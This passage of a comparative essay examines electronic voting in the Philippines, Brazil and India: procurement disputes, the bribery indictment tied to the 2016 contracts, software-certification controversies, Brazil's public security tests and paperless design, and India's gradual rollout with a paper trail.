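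Then Puerto Rico invited bids for a vote-counting system, and both companies applied. On 23 May 2012, less than two months after COMELEC agreed to buy the scanners, Dominion wrote that Smartmatic had broken the licence by competing "in the United States" and that the licence was over. Smartmatic answered the next day that Puerto Rico is not in the United States. Dominion stopped performing its side of the agreement, and Smartmatic sued in September. On 1 May 2013, in *Smartmatic International Corporation v. Dominion Voting Systems International Corporation*, the Delaware judge, Vice Chancellor Donald Parsons (2013), found "in the United States" ambiguous and refused to decide its meaning without more evidence.

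The Philippines voted 12 days later on scanners running Dominion's software, which Dominion said Smartmatic no longer had a licence to use. COMELEC had offered reviewers the source code only four days before the vote. The licence dispute is a plausible cause of the delay, since Dominion controlled the code and had stopped honouring the licence a year earlier. The Delaware ruling doesn't prove the connection, because Parsons ruled only on the meaning of four words.

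By 2013, COMELEC owned the scanners, Dominion owned the program that ran on them, and Smartmatic supplied the cards. In 2010, most poll workers had relied entirely on Smartmatic's technicians when something went wrong, and the petitioners in 2012 had argued that COMELEC lacked the trained staff to maintain the machines. A dispute between the two foreign companies over business in the Caribbean could therefore disrupt a Philippine election, and COMELEC had little power to settle it.

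### The 2016 contracts and the US indictment

Three years after buying the scanners, COMELEC leased another 93,977 machines from Smartmatic ventures, again with an option to buy.

| Date | What COMELEC contracted for | Pesos | How Smartmatic got the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2009 | Lease of 82,200 scanners, with services | 7.2 billion | Tender |
| March 2012 | Purchase of the leased scanners and related systems | 1.83 billion | Option in the 2009 contract, extended after it expired |
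| December 2012 | Memory cards | 45 million | Negotiation after two failed tenders |
| August 2015 | Lease of 23,000 machines | 1.72 billion | Tender |
| August 2015 | Lease of 70,977 machines | 6.29 billion | Tender |
| December 2015 | Transmission of results | 508 million | Tender |

The last three contracts, for the May 2016 election, were worth about $182 million in total and are the subject of a criminal case in Miami. In August 2024, a US grand jury indicted Juan Andres Bautista, who chaired COMELEC from 2015 to 2017, and three Smartmatic executives. In October 2025, a grand jury added Smartmatic's parent company, the UK-based SGO Corporation, as a defendant.

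The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) alleges that the executives inflated the invoiced cost of each voting machine by fees of $50 and $10, collected the surplus in slush funds, and moved the money through shell companies under sham contracts. About $1 million allegedly went to Bautista. He is accused of sending $960,000 of it, described as a gift, to a relative who bought a property in San Francisco.

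Prosecutors allege that the company wanted Bautista's help in keeping its business and in getting paid. Under each of the three contracts, COMELEC paid only after Bautista or his designee certified that Smartmatic had reached a milestone. In July 2016, two months after the election, one of the executives wrote to ask Bautista to use his "good office" to release 3.3 billion pesos that COMELEC still owed, more than a third of the contracts' total value. If the allegations are true, the weak point was an ordinary one, in that a single official could hold up billions of pesos and dealt directly with the company waiting for them.

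No jury has yet heard these allegations. All the defendants are presumed innocent, and Bautista and one of the executives were fugitives when prosecutors charged the company, according to *Voting Machine Company Charged in Philippine Bribery and Money Laundering Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Florida). The charges concern bribery and money laundering, not how the machines counted votes.

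SGO maintains that the Justice Department was right not to charge it in 2024. SGO Corporation (2026) argued in its motion to dismiss, filed on 10 March 2026, that it had cooperated with investigators since 2021 and handed over millions of pages, and that the government, not the evidence, had changed since the first indictment. President Donald Trump's allies had falsely accused Smartmatic of rigging the 2020 US election, and the company had sued several of them, including Fox News, for defamation. The new administration had paused enforcement of the foreign bribery law, yet it indicted a company under that law for the first time in 15 years. Prosecutors replied in the Justice Department's *Government's Response in Opposition to SGO's Motion to Dismiss* (2026) that career officials had managed a regular process and that the prosecution was neither vindictive nor selective.

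On 4 November 2026, *Judge issues major order forcing DOJ to show her how Smartmatic case came about* (Naham, 2026) reported that Judge Kathleen Williams had found "some evidence" for the company's vindictiveness claim and ordered limited disclosure. She will review documents on how the government decided to bring the charges, according to MLex's *Smartmatic vindictiveness claim against US government backed by evidence, judge says*. Her order leaves the indictment in place for now and does not address whether anyone bribed Bautista. The executives may have paid bribes even if the administration charged their employer for political reasons.

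### A ban before the bid

In 2023, before the US investigation had led to any indictments, COMELEC barred Smartmatic from the tender for the 2025 election. The Supreme Court overturned the ban in 2024 because COMELEC had imposed it before Smartmatic submitted an offer. By then, COMELEC had a contract with a new supplier, and the court let that contract stand. According to the EU Election Observation Mission's *Preliminary Statement* (2025), only one bidder qualified, and people the observers spoke to doubted the tender's transparency because COMELEC had barred the previous supplier.

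Miru Systems, a Korean company, won the contract. COMELEC had a good reason to avoid a supplier under investigation for bribing the commission's former chairman, but it could have written an integrity requirement into the tender and applied it to every bidder. Instead, it excluded the supplier early, lost in court, and raised suspicion that it had removed a competitor to help Miru.

Smartmatic won the case but lost the business. The court left COMELEC's chosen supplier in place, as it had in 2012. It voided a contract outright only in January 2004, and the country then went back to counting by hand. A judge who cancels a voting system close to an election has to consider what voters will use instead, so a challenge that succeeds late may bring no remedy.

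### Version 3.4.0 and version 3.5.0

The 2025 machines printed a slip after reading each ballot, showing the choices they had registered, as Philippine machines had done since 2016. The slip gave voters the check that COMELEC had switched off in 2010. Citizen groups and IT associations could observe the source-code review and certification. The EU mission found widespread public trust in the machines before the vote.

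Two days before the 12 May 2025 election, Harold Respicio, a lawyer running for vice-mayor in a town in Isabela province, posted on Facebook that the machines were running the wrong software. The published audit report covered version 3.4.0, but the machines had version 3.5.0. The hashes differed too. CoverStory's *Kontra Daya flags the automated election system used on Election Day* gives their opening characters as 3AD9 for the audited version and 0438 for the one in use. The Computer Professionals Union, a Philippine IT group, warned that a new version could contain a back door.

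COMELEC dismissed the claim as fake news. It said version 3.4.0 had become 3.5.0 after certification. Its chairman, George Garcia, said Respicio had seen the hash from the local source-code review, while the machines ran the final "trusted build".

Pro V&V, the testing company in Huntsville, Alabama, that reviewed the software for COMELEC, gave a somewhat different account, as reported in GMA News' *Comelec*. Miru had submitted changes on 28 March. Pro V&V said it had reviewed version 3.5 and built the final program from it by the morning of 29 March, Manila time. Its published report, dated 30 April, was out of date because it left out those changes. The company promised a corrected report in which only the file name, version number and hash would differ.

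A different hash is not evidence of fraud. Pro V&V's explanation is plausible, and careless paperwork would account for everything Respicio found. Still, the public report described a different program from the one on the machines, and hash comparison is meant to expose that discrepancy. COMELEC and its reviewer also seemed to disagree about whether the change came before or after certification. If Pro V&V is right, it reviewed the final changes in little more than a day. Publishing a line-by-line comparison of the two versions would have let outside experts judge whether that was enough time.

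Preparations again ran late. The law still required certification three months before the vote, which in 2025 meant mid-February, but Miru was changing the software six weeks after that. According to the EU Election Observation Mission, the final certification report appeared only shortly before election day, and the test results were not public.

### Polling day in 2025

By 11.30 p.m. on election day, COMELEC had received almost 91% of the local results. Garcia said poll workers had replaced only 311 machines from a reserve of 16,000, compared with 2,500 in the first few hours of the 2022 election (De Guzman, 2025, *ACM issues hound voters despite fewer machines replaced*). But about half of the reports that two watchdog projects received were still complaints about the machines. Voters described paper jams, ballots that went through only on a second try, and scanners that reacted to smudges.

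The replacement figure is a poor measure of those complaints, because a scanner that misreads a smudge keeps working and nobody replaces it. Lito Averia, who chaired the citizens' monitoring group NAMFREL, blamed heat, humidity and dust in the voting centres, and said technicians had tested the machines in clean, air-conditioned rooms. Cleaning the scanning bars solved many of the problems.

Some voters said that their printed slips listed candidates they had not chosen. Garcia answered that they had no proof, since COMELEC did not allow them to photograph the slips, and that the ballot images would show whether the slips were right. The slips let voters notice an error, but the EU Election Observation Mission observed that COMELEC offered no remedy if they found one. COMELEC also had no procedure for using the slips to verify results. The paper ballot with the voter's own marks is better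 evidence than the ballot images, which come from the same machine as the slips.

The EU observers could say little about the voting itself because COMELEC, despite a written agreement, announced before the election that they could not enter polling stations while people voted. The mission did not deploy its full team of 226, but its teams watched the count in 84 stations and rated it positively in 82.

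### Seventeen million votes or 1.4 million voters

The loudest dispute after the election was about overvotes. A Filipino voter may choose up to 12 senators. If the voter marks more, the machine cancels every Senate choice on that ballot but still counts the other contests. Within days, Facebook posts claimed that more than 16 million people had lost their Senate votes this way, compared with 1.17 million in 2019.

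The number came from real data. NAMFREL's tally, still partial on 22 May, showed 17,028,780 overvotes for senator. VERA Files' *FACT CHECK* (2025) explains that this was a count of lost votes, and that each spoiled Senate ballot wastes the 12 votes it could have given. COMELEC therefore divided by 12:

$$\frac{17{,}028{,}780}{12} = 1{,}419{,}065 \text{ voters}$$

That is 2.5% of the 56.7 million people who voted, the top of the 1.5 to 2.5% range that COMELEC gave as normal for earlier elections. The Facebook comparison with 2019 probably mixed the two methods. If the 2019 figure also counted lost votes, fewer than 100,000 people would have overvoted that year, a share far below COMELEC's range.

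COMELEC's arithmetic is correct, but it does not show why 1.4 million people's Senate votes were not counted. Some certainly marked too many names. Kontra Daya, a poll watchdog, argued that oversensitive scanners had also counted smudges as votes. On a ballot with 12 proper choices, one smudge counted as a vote would cancel all 12. Its convenor, Danny Arao, thought that this could affect the candidates between tenth and 14th place, who were competing for the last seats. Hand-checking a sample of the rejected Senate ballots would have shown how many had 13 deliberate marks. On 15 May, COMELEC turned down a losing candidate's request for a manual recount, and Garcia said that the commission had no money left for one.

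### A machine count overturned in Rosales

In Rosales, a town in Pangasinan province, a hand count of the vice-mayoral race contradicted the machine's result. Regional Trial Court 53 upheld the hand count in 2026 and overturned the machine's result. Alex Magno argued in *Fallible*, a column in the *Philippine Star*, that if the machines could fail in a small town, they could fail in a national count.

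That inference goes beyond the evidence Magno gives. He mentions neither the margin nor the reason the two counts differed. The scanners or the people counting by hand may have misread marks, or someone could have altered ballots in storage after the election. An error rate that reverses a small-town race would not change the result of a Senate race decided by hundreds of thousands of votes, but a programming error that affected every machine would be much more serious.

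Magno is right about the limits of the official audit. In 2025, COMELEC planned to hand-count ballots from 762 polling stations across the country, down from the 1,145 it chose in 2010. As in 2010, the sample could reveal a widespread fault in the national contests but little about any one town. Local candidates who suspect an error have to go to court, and the ruling in Rosales came long after the disputed winner would have taken office. Magno lists delayed project approvals and interrupted procurement among the harms to the town.

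### The tender for 2028

In November 2026, after one national election on Miru's machines, COMELEC ordered its procurement staff to start work on buying a system for the 2028 presidential election (Damicog, 2026, *Comelec orders start of bidding for 2028 automated election system*). The commission calls the design FASTrAC v2.0, short for Full Automation System with Transparency Audit/Count. It told staff to publish the technical requirements and send copies to Congress, the state auditor and the main watchdog groups before the procurement goes ahead.

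Bidding on the new machines was due to open in December (Cotoner, 2026, *COMELEC, sisimulan na sa disyembre ang bidding*). The budget is 23 billion pesos, twice what Congress approved for 2010. Garcia has tightened the eligibility rules, including closer scrutiny of companies linked to pending cases over flood-control projects (Boton, 2026, *Comelec set to bid P23 billion automated voting system*). Writing such conditions into the tender is a safer way to exclude a suspect supplier than the 2023 ban, although the courts may still have to decide how far an unproven case can count against a bidder.

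COMELEC has more time than it had in 2009. If it signs a contract by the middle of 2027, the supplier will have about ten months before the vote, as Smartmatic did before its first nationwide election. Signing earlier would leave room for a real trial, but as of November the commission had not announced when it would choose a supplier.

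## Brazil: a state-run system without a paper record

COMELEC has always got its machines from foreign companies that understood them better than it did. Brazil's Superior Electoral Court, the TSE, specified its own machine, hired private companies to build it, and since 2006 has written the software itself. This spared it most of the trouble that COMELEC had with a dominant supplier. But it also left one institution to write the software, run the elections and judge the disputes. After the first electronic vote, the TSE decided it did not need a paper record.

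### What the machines replaced

In the early 1990s, Brazilians voted for legislators by writing a name or number on the ballot, often with thousands of candidates to choose from. About a fifth of the population could not read. Almost 40% of the votes in the 1994 legislative elections were blank or invalid, as Goldsmith and Ruthrauff report in *Case Study Report on Brazil Electronic Voting*. TSE officials believed that many illiterate voters handed in blank ballots so that nobody would see them struggle to write. A dishonest counter could then fill in those ballots.

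Counting took weeks. Staff entered the totals on sheets known as maps, and some of them moved votes from one candidate to another, a common practice known as *mapismo*. After a scheme involving electoral judges came to light in Rio de Janeiro in 1994, the local electoral court had to annul and rerun the legislative elections.

The TSE could act on this quickly because it runs elections, judges disputes about them and drafts much of the electoral law. Its president chose automation in 1994, and Congress approved the court's text in September 1995 with little debate. Parties, journalists and civic groups had almost no part in the decision. A committee looked at foreign systems, including machines used in Virginia, and concluded that none suited Brazilian elections. It asked for a machine with its own power source, no network connection, a screen showing the candidate's photograph, and a numeric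 keypad. It chose the keypad because even people who could not read knew how to use a telephone. Each bidder had to supply a working model that passed 96 technical tests. Five companies bid, three passed, and the American firm Unisys won with the lowest price, about $63 million.

### Three elections instead of a pilot

The first stage came only a year after the law, in October 1996, when about 33 million people, roughly 30% of the electorate, voted on 74,127 machines in the larger cities. Another 35 million voters joined them in 1998, and in 2000 the whole country, some 100 million voters, used the machines.

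The TSE held no separate pilot, but the first two elections served as one. They were binding votes with ordinary voters and poll workers, and most Brazilians in the first and many in the second still used paper, so a serious failure would have affected only part of the country. In 1996, 3.65% of the machines had problems. According to the TSE, misuse accounted for nearly half of the cases, and hardware and software faults for about a quarter each. If the TSE had introduced the machines everywhere at once, the same rate would have meant thousands more problems on one day, in towns with less technical help. Brazil's first stage was about as rushed as the Philippine one, but Brazil had two more elections in which to correct its mistakes.

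The TSE applied one of those lessons badly. Congress had required the machines to print a copy of each vote, though not to let the voter check it. The printers failed so often in 1996 that officials did not use the slips to verify any machines. The TSE then dropped the printers, though it could have spent the next four years finding a better one.

### What the staged rollout showed about voters

The phase-in also gave the economist Thomas Fujiwara a natural experiment. In 1998, municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters used machines and smaller ones used paper. Towns just above and just below that line should be alike in everything except the voting method, so a jump in valid votes at the line measures the effect of the machines, a method called regression discontinuity design. In *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health* (2015), Fujiwara found that electronic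 voting sharply reduced the number of uncounted votes and mainly benefited less educated voters. The sample covered 5,281 municipalities, according to a summary in *What are the benefits of electronic voting in Brazilian states?* (Ribeiro, 2022). Fujiwara's 2010 draft put the gain at 11% of the electorate, people who had been turning out without casting a vote that counted.

He then asked whether politicians responded. Spending data existed only by state, so he used the share of each state's voters who were eligible for machines in 1998, $S_i$. The lecture slides *Lecture 8 Voting III* set out the two comparisons:

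$$y_{i,1998}-y_{i,1994}=\alpha_{1998}+\theta_{1998}S_i+\beta_{1998}X_i+\varepsilon_{i,1998}$$

$$y_{i,2002}-y_{i,1998}=\alpha_{2002}+\theta_{2002}S_i+\beta_{2002}X_i+\varepsilon_{i,2002}$$

Here $y$ is an outcome such as health spending in state $i$, and $X_i$ is the state's other characteristics. If the newly counted voters changed policy, the change should come first in states with many machines in 1998, which makes $\theta_{1998}$ positive. The other states should catch up once everyone had machines, which makes $\theta_{2002}$ negative. An ordinary long-run difference between urban and rural states would usually give both coefficients the same sign.

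Fujiwara found the predicted reversal. Spending shifted towards health care, poorer women made more prenatal visits, and fewer babies had low birth weights. These results are based on 27 states, counting the federal district, so they are less secure than the finding about valid votes.

The gain probably came from the keypad and the photographs. Neither depends on keeping votes only in electronic form, so a machine with a working printer should have helped the same voters.

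### From contractors to the court's own programmers

For the first decade, outside companies wrote the software. Unisys hired a Brazilian firm, Microbase, whose operating system auditors generally could not inspect. Later models ran a version of Microsoft Windows. The TSE gave the work to its own staff in 2006 and moved to Linux, an open-source system, in 2008.

The change allowed the court to switch manufacturers without changing the voting system, which COMELEC has never been able to do. Diebold-Procomp, successor to one of the losing bidders of 1996, later won the contracts to build the machines and delivered 194,000 of them in 2009, but the TSE decided what software ran on them.

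The court still depended on parts it did not make. In 2008, 12 years after Brazil began voting electronically, a flaw in the code caused one brand of memory card to fail, and officials in Belém, Goiânia and Recife had to replace about 30% of the machines on election day. Old hardware was a more lasting constraint. Models from 2009 on contain a security chip that can store cryptographic keys, but the court wanted all its machines to be interchangeable and to run the same version of the software. So in 2018, it was still designing key storage around a 2007 model without the chip.

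Nobody outside the court certified the software. Activists and academics say the TSE also failed to give parties the legally required access to the code in the first three elections. Access improved after 2000, but reviewers had only a few days on the court's computers and had to sign non-disclosure agreements. Some found that the TSE had changed the code after they had seen it. Only two parties took part regularly. Eight scientists from the University of Campinas carried out the first full independent audit in 2001 and 2002. They judged the system "robust, secure, and trustworthy" and made eight recommendations, all of which the TSE says it adopted.

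### Seals, tally sheets and test votes

Aranha, Barbosa and colleagues describe the official routine in *Execução de código arbitrário na urna eletrônica brasileira*. A few months before the vote, the TSE compiles the source code at a public sealing ceremony and sends the resulting program to the regional electoral courts. Staff there write it to memory cards, each used to install the software on up to 50 machines, and a judge signs the seals that protect the machines' ports. On election day, every machine prints its zero-vote report and, after voting closes, its tally sheet. Poll workers sign copies of the tally sheet for the parties and post one at the polling station. The TSE later publishes the digital versions online so anyone can compare the two.

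Comparing the posted sheets with the official totals works well against *mapismo*. If a clerk altered a total on its way to Brasília, it would no longer match the sheet posted on a classroom door the previous evening. The comparison cannot detect a machine that recorded the votes wrongly.

To check that the machines record votes correctly, the TSE relies on what it used to call the parallel vote. In the version Goldsmith and Ruthrauff describe, representatives of the parties and the bar association draw two machines per state the day before the election, take them to the state capital and cast known votes on them. The TSE says the test has never found an irregularity, but two machines per state is a small sample. If 1% of machines had faulty software, a random draw of 54 machines nationwide would miss all of them more than half the time. The courts tested more than 600 in 2022, and a random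 sample of that size would almost certainly include a faulty machine at the same 1% rate.

Besides objecting to the sample size, critics worried that somebody could tamper with the other machines after the draw, or that malicious code could detect the test because no real voters were identifying themselves. In 2022, the TSE therefore tried the test at some polling stations, where volunteers unlocked the machines with their own fingerprints.

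### Public attacks in 2009 and 2012

Since 2009, the TSE has also invited outsiders to attack the machine. In the first round, testers saw no source code, and the winner picked up radio signals from the keypad to learn how people voted. The TSE said it then shielded the keypad. Ballot secrecy remains exposed to this kind of interception when nobody at the polling station watches for the equipment, as Brito, Teodoro and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Electromagnetic Side-Channel Attacks Threaten Electronic Polling Stations?*

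In March 2012, testers saw the code for the first time. The nine teams had three days to study it and, two weeks later, three days to carry out attacks that the organisers had approved. Diego Aranha, a computer scientist at the University of Brasília, led the winning team. *Software Vulnerabilities in the Brazilian Voting Machine*, by Aranha, Karam and colleagues, gives their account.

The team targeted a file that stores every vote in shuffled order. A computer shuffles by applying a fixed procedure to a starting number, called the seed, and anyone who knows the seed can undo the shuffle. The programmers had used the time of day as the seed, and the machine printed that time on its zero-vote report. The team recovered the exact order of the votes in simulated elections with up to 475 voters. A poll worker with a list of arrivals could then have matched names to votes. The attack would leave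 no trace because it used only files that the parties receive after every election.

The evaluators gave the team 0.0313 points out of a possible 400. They classified the attack as causing a failure rather than fraud, and deducted points because the testers had handled the machine and broken a seal, which any simulated election would require. The team still won, and the TSE said it had fixed the flaw.

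Aranha's team also reported that all of the roughly half a million machines encrypted their memory cards with the same key, and that the cards carried an unencrypted copy of it. Anyone who extracted the key from one card could read all of them. The team did not have time to exploit this flaw.

### The key that stayed in the code

The TSE held no test in 2014. In 2016 it made testers sign non-disclosure agreements, then relaxed the terms after protests. In the 2017 round, Aranha returned with a new team, and the shared key was still there. The testers worked on the TSE's computers without internet access or a compiler, the tool that turns source code into a running program, and had little paper for notes. The TSE had removed the keys from the code it showed them but overlooked one in the newest version. The testers memorised it a byte at a time so they could use it at the test bench.

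With the key, the team could read the card that installs the software. Almost every file on it had a digital signature so that the machine would reject an altered copy, but two shared libraries, files of code that other programs use, had none. One kept the event log, and the other created the key that protected the stored votes. The machine ran whatever code the team added to these two files. The team altered the log, read the stored votes and made the screen urge people to vote for an invented candidate. They also stopped votes from reaching memory, which the software detected and reported as an error. They had prepared a subtler attack that would change votes, but each attempt took 30 to 40 minutes to load, and the organisers ended the event at 6 p.m. on the last day, before the team could run it on a real machine.

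The signatures were missing because someone had manually compiled the list of files to sign and left two out. According to the TSE, the libraries also carried a second, internal signature as a backup, but the code that should have checked it had a bug, and so did the test of that code. Federal Police experts in the same event obtained the key without using the source code, so hiding the code better would not have protected the key.

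The TSE said it would strengthen the signature checks and remove the keys from the source code, so that each machine would compute them when it started. Aranha and colleagues called this a more complicated way of hiding the key, and recommended using separate keys for smaller areas and eventually storing them all in the security chip.

A real attacker would have needed access to the cards while officials were preparing them, and would have had to get past seals and test votes. These obstacles make fraud by an outsider hard, but they are less reassuring against an insider, who would also have had more than a few days. The test conditions tended to understate what a patient attacker could do.

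The TSE reported less serious findings in later rounds. In 2021, testers carried out 29 attack plans, and five exposed weaknesses. One team placed a false panel over the keypad to capture the voter's choices. The court reported that nobody had changed a vote, and invited the successful teams back in 2022 to check the repairs. These rounds are useful evidence that the machines have improved, but the TSE chose the rules, the scope and the evaluators.

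### Why Brazil still has no paper record

| Year | Attempt to introduce paper | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Congress requires a printed copy of each vote | Printers fail in 1996 and the TSE drops them |
| 2002 | Congress orders a trial of slips that voters can check | Congress ends the requirement in 2003 at the TSE's request |
| 2009 | Congress requires a paper trail by 2014 | Supreme Court suspends the law in 2011 and strikes it down in 2013 |
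| 2015 | Congress overrides a presidential veto to require printing | Supreme Court suspends the law in 2018 and strikes it down in 2020 |
| 2021 | Constitutional amendment | 229 deputies vote for it and 218 against; it needed 308 |

After the 2002 trial in about 150 municipalities, the TSE concluded that printers caused more errors and brought back the problems of paper. Supporters of the slips answered that the court had barely trained poll workers or informed voters, and so had set the trial up to fail. Congress ordered the machines to keep the shuffled file of individual votes in place of paper, and Aranha's team unscrambled that file in 2012. The file also could not do the job of paper, because the voting software writes it.

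The main legal objection to printing votes was secrecy. A poll worker clearing a printer jam might see someone's vote, and the Supreme Court accepted this argument when it suspended the 2009 law. Congress had also wanted to disconnect the terminal that identifies voters from the one that records their choices, and the judges feared that people could then vote more than once. The TSE also cited the cost, the effect of heat and humidity on paper and printers, and the danger of having people handle ballots again, since that was how earlier fraud had been committed.

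Computer scientists replied that the slips would be used only to check the machines' results at a sample of stations, not to bring back the old count. Aranha and colleagues acknowledged that paper doesn't solve every problem, since researchers had found flaws in Argentine machines that kept both paper and electronic records. But they saw no other way to make the result independent of the software.

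The scientists have the stronger technical argument. A printer jam exposes one voter's choice to one poll worker, whereas the 2012 flaw exposed the votes of whole polling stations, and a software fault could affect every machine in the country. The TSE's failed printers date from 1996 and 2002. Its fear about people handling the slips is more serious. If slips went missing or got wet in a few towns, any losing candidate could dispute the result. A paper trail would also need guarded boxes and clear rules for mismatches, both of which the Philippines struggled with in 2010.

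Without paper slips, a losing candidate has few ways to get the result checked. Goldsmith and Ruthrauff report that Brazil had held no recounts since it adopted the machines, and that the TSE told candidates who wanted a full audit that they would have to pay more than $1 million. The PSDB, which narrowly lost the 2014 presidential election, carried out its own audit. It found no fraud but complained that the system did not allow a proper check.

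### From a technical complaint to a campaign

Jair Bolsonaro, president from 2019 to 2022, went beyond that complaint and alleged that fraud had denied him a first-round victory in the 2018 election, which he won in the runoff. In July 2021, he promised proof in a live broadcast, then conceded that he had only "indications". He backed the amendment that failed the following month. In July 2022, he repeated his claims to foreign ambassadors he had summoned to his residence.

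The TSE tried to answer with more transparency, and in 2021 it invited the armed forces onto a new transparency committee. Officers used the seat to send the court long lists of questions. On 30 October 2022, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva beat Bolsonaro by 2.1 million votes, a margin of less than two percentage points. The Defence Ministry published its report on 9 November. It had found no discrepancy between the tally sheets it checked and the published results, but it said its limited access to the code prevented it from ruling out malicious software in the machines. The next day, the ministry added that the report did not exclude the possibility of fraud.

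The Defence Ministry's statement was literally true, and it would be true of any paperless machine, which is why it was so useful to people who had already decided that there had been fraud. A hand count of paper slips could have resolved the ministry's uncertainty within days. It might not have ended the dispute, since false claims about Antrim County survived a hand count.

On 22 November, Bolsonaro's Liberal Party asked the TSE to throw out the runoff votes from about 280,000 machines, all of them models older than 2020. Their event logs all showed the same identification number instead of each machine's own. The party calculated that Bolsonaro had won on the remaining machines. The fault was real but did not affect the votes, and other data in the files still linked each log to its machine and polling station. Justice Alexandre de Moraes, the TSE's president, pointed out that the first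 round had used the same machines. He gave the party 24 hours to extend its challenge to that round, in which it had won more seats in the lower house than any other party. When the party declined, Moraes rejected the request and fined its coalition 22.9 million reais for litigating in bad faith.

On 8 January 2023, Bolsonaro's supporters stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace. In June, the TSE barred him from office for eight years over the meeting with the ambassadors. In September 2025, a panel of the Supreme Court convicted him of plotting a coup and sentenced him to more than 27 years in prison. Prosecutors said the attacks on the voting system had been preparation for the coup. The courts enforced the law against an attempt to overturn an election, but judges from the same small group also ran the vote, rejected the challenge to it and punished the challenger.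 Goldsmith and Ruthrauff had described that arrangement as a conflict of interest a decade earlier.

### The October 2026 election

Bolsonaro's son Flávio, a senator, ran against Lula in 2026. Neither won a majority on 4 October (PBS News, *Bolsonaro and Lula head to a runoff in Brazil's presidential election*, 2026), so they faced each other in a runoff on 25 October. By noon that day, officials had replaced 900 of 499,248 voting machines (0.18%), and no polling station had needed paper ballots (Morales, *Brazil Replaces 900 Voting Machines by Noon*, 2026).

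The trouble came at 5.01 p.m., a minute after polls were due to close, when Supreme Court justice Cristiano Zanin extended voting until 7 p.m., according to MercoPress's *A judge appointed by Jair Bolsonaro rejects his son's case* (2026). Lula's coalition had asked for more time because of bus shortages in cities such as Salvador and São Paulo, and Bolsonaro's campaign had asked for an extension in places hit by floods and power cuts. The order applied only to polling stations that were still open. The TSE stopped publishing results until the new closing time. Its president, Kassio Nunes Marques, said the court had never extended voting before and such a step needed planning, according to Senado Notícias' *Presidente do TSE confirma reeleição de Lula e faz balanço do pleito* (2026).

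Lula won with a record 64,256,232 votes (Silva, 2026, *Lula Sets Brazil Vote Record, 64.3 Million*). Flávio Bolsonaro called the extension unacceptable, noted that Zanin had once been Lula's lawyer, refused to recognise the result and demanded a new election. US President Donald Trump also questioned Lula's victory. Nunes Marques, whom Jair Bolsonaro had appointed to the Supreme Court, answered that the extension had not changed the result. Voters cast 34,300 votes after 5 p.m., far fewer than Lula's margin of 4.43 million (Jornal de Brasília, 2026, *Flávio Bolsonaro, que não reconhece derrota, disse em sabatina que respeitaria resultado*).

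The machines log the time of each vote, which is presumably how the TSE could give that number overnight. With paper slips that had no time on them, officials could not have separated the late votes from the rest. The figure does not resolve the complaint that some stations stayed open while others had already closed, but the margin was about 130 times the number of late votes, so the difference in closing times could hardly have affected the outcome.

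Within 24 hours, Flávio Bolsonaro dropped his plan to seek annulment of the election (Bahia Notícias, *Flávio Bolsonaro desiste de pedir anulação da eleição*). He said he would instead ask the courts to disqualify Lula's ticket, arguing that the president had abused economic power (Grandi, 2026, *Flávio pedirá cassação da chapa de Lula*). His party accepted Lula's victory in a statement the same day (Bonin, 2026, *PL de Flávio Bolsonaro reconhece resultado da eleição e vitória de Lula*). Valdemar Costa Neto, who had led the party in 2022 when it asked the TSE to discard the votes from 280,000 machines, signed the statement.

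## India: a slow rollout, with a paper trail added later

India, like Brazil, kept the design of its voting machines under state control and started without a paper record of each vote. Its first general election held entirely on machines came 22 years after the first trial. Engineering accounts for little of that delay, since two state-owned companies had working models by 1981. A court case, a change in the law and years of political argument took up the rest. The paper trail came only after three general elections in which the machines' memories held the only record of almost every vote.

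### A trial without a law

The chief election commissioner proposed a voting machine in 1977. In May 1982, the ECI used the machines in an election at 50 polling stations in Parur, a constituency of the Kerala state assembly. It tried them in ten more constituencies over the next year, according to CEO Delhi's *Theme 10*, a set of training slides for election officials.

A. C. Jose, who lost in Parur by 123 votes, went to court. In 1984, the Supreme Court ruled that election law provided only for ballot papers and that the ECI could not introduce machines on its own authority. No one had shown that the machines miscounted. The court threw out the votes from the 50 stations and ordered a new poll there on paper, which Jose won.

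Parliament changed the law in December 1988, and a committee of experts approved the machines in April 1990. The ECI still waited until 1998 to use them again, in 16 constituencies in Madhya Pradesh, Rajasthan and Delhi. It used them in 45 of the 543 parliamentary constituencies in 1999, then in whole states, and across the country in 2004.

This sequence was much safer than the Philippine one. A breakdown in 1998 would have spoiled 16 local contests, and by 2004 the ECI had years of experience with ordinary voters and poll workers. Each stage tested whether people could use the machine and whether it kept working, but none tested a way for a losing candidate to check the count, because none existed.

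### A machine that counts button presses

The fullest public description of the current machine is by Justice Sanjiv Khanna (2024) in *Association for Democratic Reforms versus Election Commission of India*, the Supreme Court's main ruling on the subject. The machine has three parts. A polling officer keeps the control unit, which stores the votes. The voting compartment contains the ballot unit (a panel with 16 buttons) and the printer, which India added after 2013.

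The officer presses a key to allow one vote. The voter presses the button beside a candidate's name and party symbol, and the printer shows a slip with the same details behind a window for seven seconds. The control unit records the vote only after a sensor detects that the slip has dropped into a closed box. The machine runs on a battery, has no network connection and accepts at most four votes a minute. On counting day, officials press a key to display the totals.

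The control unit records that somebody pressed button 3, for example, but stores no names. A paper label on the ballot unit shows the voter which candidate button 3 belongs to. Bharat Electronics Limited (BEL), under the Ministry of Defence, and Electronics Corporation of India Limited (ECIL), under the Department of Atomic Energy, write the program and burn it into a chip that can be programmed only once.

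Khanna gave this design a lot of weight. The factory programs the chip long before anyone knows who will stand, and the order of candidates differs between constituencies, so a dishonest programmer could not know which button to favour. This is a good argument against fraud built in blindly at the factory, but a weaker one against someone who reaches the machine after the ballot order is final, or against a program written to wait for a signal.

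Using two state companies spared the ECI the trouble that COMELEC had with foreign suppliers and their licences. It also left the manufacturers in the hands of the sitting government, which contests every general election. Outside scrutiny is limited. A committee of professors approves the design and vets the software, and a government laboratory tests it. As of August 2024, the committee had four members, two of whom had also served on the committee appointed in 2005. In September 2023, the Supreme Court refused to order an independent audit of the source code, holding that this was a policy matter for the ECI and that the petitioner had brought no evidence of a breach of duty.

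The ECI tests its machines thoroughly before an election. The manufacturers' engineers press each of the 16 buttons six times on every machine. Party representatives then choose 5% of the machines for runs of 500 to 1,200 votes and compare the results with the paper slips. The longest runs come close to the 1,500 votes that a machine may take on polling day, so they should expose most memory faults of the kind that Rivest and Wack described. Software assigns the machines at random, first to constituencies and then to polling stations. On the morning of the vote, officials cast 50 test votes in front of the candidates' agents and count the slips. A test like this would also have exposed the Philippine memory-card fault, but India runs several other tests weeks earlier.

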